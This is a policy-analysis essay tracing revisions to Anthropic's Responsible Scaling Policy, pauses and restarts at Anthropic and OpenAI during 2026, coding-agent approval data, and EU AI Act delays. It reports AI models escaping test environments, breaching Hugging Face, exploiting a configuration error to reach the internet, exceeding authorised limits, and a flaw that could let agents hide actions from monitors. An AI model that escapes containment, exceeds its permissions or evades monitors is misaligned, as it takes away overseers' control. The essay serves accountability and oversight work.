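In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first frontier safety frameworks. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the original promise. Version 3.0, published nine months later, replaced that promise with a duty to delay that applies only in certain competitive situations.

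The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a change log for all of them, so outsiders can compare each later version with the original.

| Version | Pause commitment | Escape clause | Security standard | AI research threshold |
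|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Sept 2023) | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | An "extreme emergency" | Detailed controls for each ASL | None of its own |
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | Same | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Required outcomes instead of detailed controls | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
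| 2.1 (March 2025) | Same | Same | Same | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically faster scaling |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Same | Same | ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Same |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Delay only if Anthropic leads, or if all close rivals are careful | None needed, since the default is lower | At least ASL-3; more is a recommendation to the industry | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
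| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same, but Anthropic notes that it may also pause in other cases | Same | Same | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace expected without AI's help |
| 3.2 and 3.3 (April and May 2026) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same | Same | Same | The pace must also be double the fastest earlier one |

### Looser tests in version 2.0

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models every three months, spend 1% of computing power on drawing out their full abilities, and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.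 The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

Version 2.0 then extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold margin. It also replaced the fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but from then on it only prompted more testing and faster preparation.

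Some of these changes probably corrected a bad rule. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict safety margins with confidence. But outsiders can check whether a company tested on time far more easily than whether it made a good case that its model was safe. Version 2.0 therefore weakened the old commitments gradually, even where the reasons were sound. It also added protections, including the first threshold for AI research and formal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

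### The promise to define the next level

In version 1.0 Anthropic had also promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before it built an ASL-3 model. This mattered because a company that already has a powerful model to sell will be tempted to write a standard the model can meet.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that it had not defined ASL-4 and accused it of quietly abandoning its promise to do so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date because later versions had changed how the levels worked. It also called the ASL-3 safeguards a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them.

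The change log in version 3.4 supports the company on the main point. Its March 2025 entry records a decision "not to maintain" the commitment, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neatly grouped levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. If the entry is accurate, Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier commitment two months before releasing Opus 4 and broke no rule then in force.

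However, the critics were right that Anthropic dropped the promise quietly. The company also announces changes on the policy's web page, where it described the March 2025 update as minor and listed three changes, but not the withdrawn promise. Anyone who relied on that page would have thought the commitment still stood. Anthropic had also dropped it just before it would have mattered.

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4. It changed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a public model into answering than to steal its weights, and that few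 employees could steal them. Both points are plausible, but they were just as true in October 2024. This was also gradual weakening, although Anthropic announced it on its web page and in its change log.

### How the escape clause became the default

Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening the restrictions.

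Version 2.0 dropped the requirement for an emergency involving a rogue state, so that an ordinary careless competitor could justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic could lower its own if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and urge the US government to regulate.

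Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic no longer needs an exception, because it promises less. The policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its competitors do, such as protections at least as strong as ASL-3. A second list covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including security that could withstand most hacking by leading states. Anthropic says of the measures on this second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

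Beyond this lower baseline, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

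Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build equally powerful models, one competitor is careless, and Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to stop unless it could claim an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 would have required it to stop or openly invoke the escape clause. Version 3.0 allows it to continue, because it isn't clearly ahead and one competitor is careless. This is close to the real situation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

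The two duties to delay also cover fewer dangers than the old promise. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it passes the AI research threshold, so a model that could help create a new biological weapon but couldn't greatly speed up AI research would trigger neither duty.

If the argument that Anthropic adds little to the total risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Version 3.0 requires additional approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must approve the decision, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of its competitors' safeguards and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

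Anthropic openly repealed its commitment to pause unilaterally, explaining the decision in the policy itself and announcing it in a separate post. Part of the explanation is misleading, because it makes the old commitment seem more rigid than it was. Anthropic says the previous policy committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but version 2 already had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its commitments if rivals were careless.

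### The arguments over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

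Such a pause would make the world less safe only if Anthropic's research and example would remove more risk from the rest of the industry than its next model would add. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of either amount, and a company that earns money by continuing has an incentive to overestimate how much risk it removes.

Karnofsky argues that the old rules, which he helped design, distorted safety work. Anthropic's experience with its threshold for automating entry-level research gives this some support. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted, however, that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Karnofsky described pressure to declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that pressure would matter most in doubtful cases like this one.

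Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risk that the model pursued goals of its own, but not to pause. The nearest replacement covers models with opportunities for sabotage and requires Anthropic to discuss them in its new Risk Reports. Karnofsky's criticism may be correct, but the timing also fits a less generous explanation, that Anthropic changed a test it was close to failing.

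Karnofsky also says that Anthropic never meant the commitments to be irrevocable. The company has revised them often, and in version 3.0 it says that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". But a promise to stop at a threshold is useful only if it lasts until the company reaches it. Anthropic could have reserved the right to change its tests and still given a year's notice before ending the pause commitment. It had never promised such notice, but giving it would have made a revocable commitment more useful.

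Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, think it was better for Anthropic to change its policy openly than to leave in place a promise it would not keep, but they worry that rivals may weaken their own commitments in response. Their argument for open change is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken its promise. Someone who thinks it would have paused as promised should see version 3.0 as a loss of protection, however honestly the company explained it. Any further loosening by competitors would be hard to attribute to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already adopted a clause in 2025 that let it relax its safeguards if a rival was careless.

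Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, object that people relied on the pause commitment and that withdrawing it makes Anthropic's next promise less credible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) unintentionally strengthens their case. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He doesn't say how many joined because of the pause commitment. But if some did, the company benefited from the commitment before withdrawing it, and future recruits have reason to discount what it tells them.

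Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes an exchange about whether to trust Anthropic's intentions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons for doubt, including the end of the company's unilateral commitments. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that included delaying a model called Mythos and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by making these decisions. They are good evidence that the company sometimes puts safety before revenue. A commitment, however, lets outsiders know beforehand what the company will do. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but nobody could have predicted that from version 3.0 of the policy.

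### A moving threshold for AI research

The AI research threshold has become the most important definition in the policy because both duties to delay depend on it, as does Anthropic's duty to have outsiders review a heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since version 3.0.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that AI could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and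 that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the models' effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. According to Anthropic's web page, readers could also have understood version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would usually be easier to achieve. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading and replaced fixed dates with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which is harder for outsiders to check. But the word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in its data.

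Anthropic's two accounts of this change don't quite match. On the web page, Anthropic says the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the change log it mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to meet. Version 3.1 required the current rate of progress to be at least twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 also required it to be at least twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

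For example, suppose progress on an index once reached 10 points a year but would now be only 6 without AI, because the easy improvements are used up. With AI, it is 13. That rate would meet the threshold in version 3.1, because it is more than twice 6. Version 3.4 would require 20, twice the earlier rate of 10. Anthropic explains in its change log that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that AI which merely offsets a slowdown may not lead to it. This is a reasonable purpose for the threshold, but a company whose progress would halve without AI relies on AI for much of its research, which may warrant a separate warning.

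Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and the non-profit METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week later. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. If that factor compares the current rate with the fastest earlier one (h), a value of c only 1.5% lower than h would have been enough for Anthropic to reach the pace in version 3.1. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

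Before version 3.3, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that "significantly help" well-supported teams to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 made the threshold stricter by including weapons about as harmful as COVID-19. But it now applies only to models that can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is arguably much more than significant help.

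### Risk Reports and the Roadmap in practice

Version 3.0 introduced two duties that add protection. Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models in a Risk Report every three to six months, say whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where its safeguards have changed since the last report. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for improving its safeguards, and report whether it meets them. Earlier versions had reports on individual models, but no regular account of the total risk from the company's models.

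Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, which fits the schedule. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. This makes changes harder to miss.

Anthropic also strengthened the duty in version 3.2 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. Since version 3.4, the company must disclose every redaction in the public report.

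But Anthropic has already loosened the duty in other ways. In version 3.0, it promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, whereas in version 3.4 it promises the full report to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted copies to the rest. Anthropic announced this change and attributed it to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Staff who see the full report can spot misleading redactions, so letting fewer of them see it weakens that check, even if 200 is still a lot of people.

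Two smaller changes are harder to find in the change log. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report, but in version 3.4 Anthropic says only that it will seek comprehensive internal feedback. The log lists a change in how the company uses feedback, but not the change in who gives it. Version 3.0 also covered internal models that posed a significantly greater risk than public models, for any kind of risk in the policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to include an unreleased model only if the greater risk comes from misaligned goals or automated research, so a greater risk of biological weapons would not be enough. The log includes a reference to refined rules for updates between reports, but no explanation of this narrowing.

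The policy did not require an external review, because Anthropic had not concluded that its models were highly capable. Anthropic still gave METR access to the private report, unreleased benchmark scores and its researchers. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but publicly disagreed about the threshold. This mixed review is better evidence of accountability than full approval would have been.

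However, the public can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it will apply to most evidence about this threshold, so readers will often have to trust the reviewer.

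Progress on the Roadmap looks good so far. By April 2026 the company had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It had also aimed to build, by January 2027, a system as good at finding ways round its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, and preserves the original wording so that readers can compare it with the result. Anthropic judged the result itself by comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. The Roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", so how the company responds to missing one will be more revealing.

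The harder test of version 3 began on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

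Both statements can be true, because either a trend or a single model can meet the threshold. But external review is compulsory only when a report covers "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold. If the trend has crossed it but no single model has, it isn't clear whether the review is now compulsory. The duty to delay when Anthropic leads is clearer about timing, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company will "imminently develop", but it still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

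## How AI developers loosened and tightened safeguards in practice

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly stopped training runs, tests or releases, and later restarted most of them. These decisions are better evidence of how a company treats its safeguards than the wording of its policy. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, although some of their disclosures were embarrassing.

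### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of employees. The model was more persistent than earlier models and sometimes found ways around restrictions that had stopped them. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour beforehand. The company withdrew the model, trained it to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

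OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access.

This is how supporters say trials should work. The company started small, found a problem, and tested the fix before letting people use the model again. But it gave no figures for the replays and no pass mark, and it published its account several weeks after restoring access, too late for outsiders to question the decision.

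OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less, and says it did so "without weakening the safeguards". That may be true, because a cautious first version will raise many false alarms, but a monitor that was gradually becoming less effective would also interrupt less. For outsiders to tell the difference, OpenAI would have to publish how much misbehaviour the monitor missed before and after the tuning.

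### The pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

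OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each job individually. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller runs produced "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model behaves as intended.

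On 28 August, ten days after that announcement, OpenAI restarted the large run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI had announced what kind of evidence it wanted but not how much, and it decided for itself when it had enough.

The new safeguards were nevertheless substantial. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

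The breach was only one of the reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August the company had found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the breach, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. The capability threshold worked as intended, before Astra had harmed anyone.

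On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In simulations based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already knew about. The company limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group. It told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", a condition outsiders can't check (*OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns*, 2026).

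### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer appear to have had some effect.

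OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used, blocked internet access during training, and resumed on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

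OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the non-profits it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

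In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI still cited the model as one it had held back for safety reasons. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because the company gave up sales to waiting customers. But OpenAI has not published the criteria the model must meet before release.

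### Anthropic's halted tests and frozen environments

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company halted outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks.

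To restart the outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. For example, tests should normally run without internet access, and a monitor should end any run that leaves its permitted scope. Most of the training environments resumed with a new classifier that flags attempts to escape. Some stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, decided for itself when it had met them.

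Outside testing is a safeguard. While the tests were suspended, Anthropic's models were less likely to cause an accident, but outsiders learned less about them. The suspension was probably justified, but it would have weakened protection if it had continued indefinitely.

Anthropic had already tightened its training before these incidents. In April, after its training environments had multiplied faster than it could check them, it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and readmitted those only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Setting such criteria in advance is good practice, although Anthropic did not publish them.

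None of this prevented the incidents. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and the security work had mostly not covered outside evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

| What stopped | Condition for resuming | Who judged it met | Could outsiders check? |
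|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Better results in replays, with no published pass mark | OpenAI | No, the disclosure came after access resumed |
| OpenAI's largest training run | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Not before the restart |
| OpenAI's training in September | Repairs to flaws found in escape tests | OpenAI | Not before the restart |
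| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's "safety standards", without details | Still held back in November | No |
| Outside hacking tests of Anthropic's models | Testers commit to a list of practices | Anthropic | Partly, since the list is public and testers have to apply it |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | A new classifier, and manual review for some | Anthropic | Not before the restart, but it planned a METR review of the incidents |

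### A year of mostly stricter practice

Most of these decisions made safeguards stricter, and the companies did not return to the old arrangements when they resumed work. Anyone who claims that safeguards generally erode has to explain this record. NASA, by contrast, grew more tolerant of damage to the shuttle. A company's practice can also differ greatly from its written policy. In February Anthropic weakened its written promise to pause, but in April it froze its training environments.

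The record on protection is less reassuring. The July breach involved an OpenAI model that nobody was monitoring, and Anthropic's review of its training environments was "under strain" by the spring. Models at both companies had advanced faster than the checks on them, which is policy drift, so some of the tightening may only have restored lost protection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI and alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", though no court has yet tested that claim.

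Companies also have more reason to publicise a new safeguard than a relaxed one, so outsiders are likely to hear about tightening first. But companies don't always disclose tightening right away. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's statement that its most capable models would need no pause if the company followed its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses two weeks later.

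A few months is too short a time to tell whether the stricter practice will last. The monitoring will keep using a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, long after the public has forgotten the breach. If the practice weakens, it will probably start with exceptions for runs that staff consider low-risk, which is roughly how the model behind the breach came to be unmonitored.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite and its preparedness team

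OpenAI slowed Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it was about to replace. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Most of the text dated from December 2023, according to Constantin, though OpenAI had loosened parts of it in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by late November 2026.

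OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. These reviews would make the company's practice stricter. However, the post also says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't commit the company to a check on the people who want to proceed. A blog post doesn't replace the framework, so this wording matters only if it reappears in the new version.

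Who carries out this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

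Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Constantin argues that no single team sees all the risks together any more, though Jain may. Specialists who work closely with the people building a model might spot problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to object to a release that their own team is working towards. Whether the change weakened the safeguard depends on who can still delay a release, which neither the report nor the denial makes clear.

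### A pilot for outside assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "pilot embedded assessors". According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine one large training run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

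This is more access than outsiders usually had before. Researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach spent only six days at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The assessors also have some protection against pressure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine.

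The pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

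He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord sets a lower standard than the pledge, so the pilot looks better when compared with it. The end dates are also a weakness, because they apply to a safeguard rather than an exemption.

### How often people let coding agents act alone

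The imaginary laboratory required an employee to approve every outside action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, long had a similar default of asking its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these requests off, and Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The figure was over 40% among users with around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

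Anthropic sees "a steady accumulation of trust" in these numbers. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they may have stopped approving each step and begun to watch for trouble instead. Their trust could be reasonable, since by the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious error rule out an error rate above about one in 250. That assurance may be enough for mistakes a user can undo, but not for deleting a company's database. Part of the increase may also have occurred because cautious people who disliked the agent stopped using it before their 750th session.

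The alternative explanation is that users get used to approving requests and stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users accept 97% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone can't show which explanation is right, because a careful user would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

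Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with a known right answer. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one harmless request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, a good record does not justify accepting a plainly dangerous command, so the decline looks more like habituation than earned trust.

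Anthropic then removed the approvals in stages. Its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, was optional at first. On 14 August it became the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. Business customers were to follow. The change took the form of a staged rollback, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that protection increased. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to 943. Many users had already given up the old safeguard, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

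Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the company benefits when agents work longer without interruption. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. A flaw in the classifier affects everyone who relies on it, whereas inattentive users don't all overlook the same command.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review better if they are asked less often. When Claude Code presents whole plans for approval instead of single commands, users reject 39% of the plans.

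## Postponed duties, trial exemptions and disclosure rules in AI law

Anthropic and OpenAI could change most of their safeguards without outside approval. Legal duties are harder to change because legislators have to vote on them, but a legislature can weaken a duty without repealing it. It can postpone the start date, as the EU and Colorado did with their main AI laws, or exempt some companies from the rules for a trial period. California and New York have also passed laws requiring large developers to explain material changes to their frontier safety frameworks.

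### The EU delays its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The most demanding cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

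Stand-alone high-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than before, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, gained a larger role in enforcement. A provider that decides its own system isn't high-risk must enter it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but negotiators kept a lighter version, according to Freshfields, so there is still a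 record of which providers judged themselves exempt.

The Commission justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on companies. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act, but without one it has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate human oversight mean. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this made businesses worry about the August 2026 date. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that they were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

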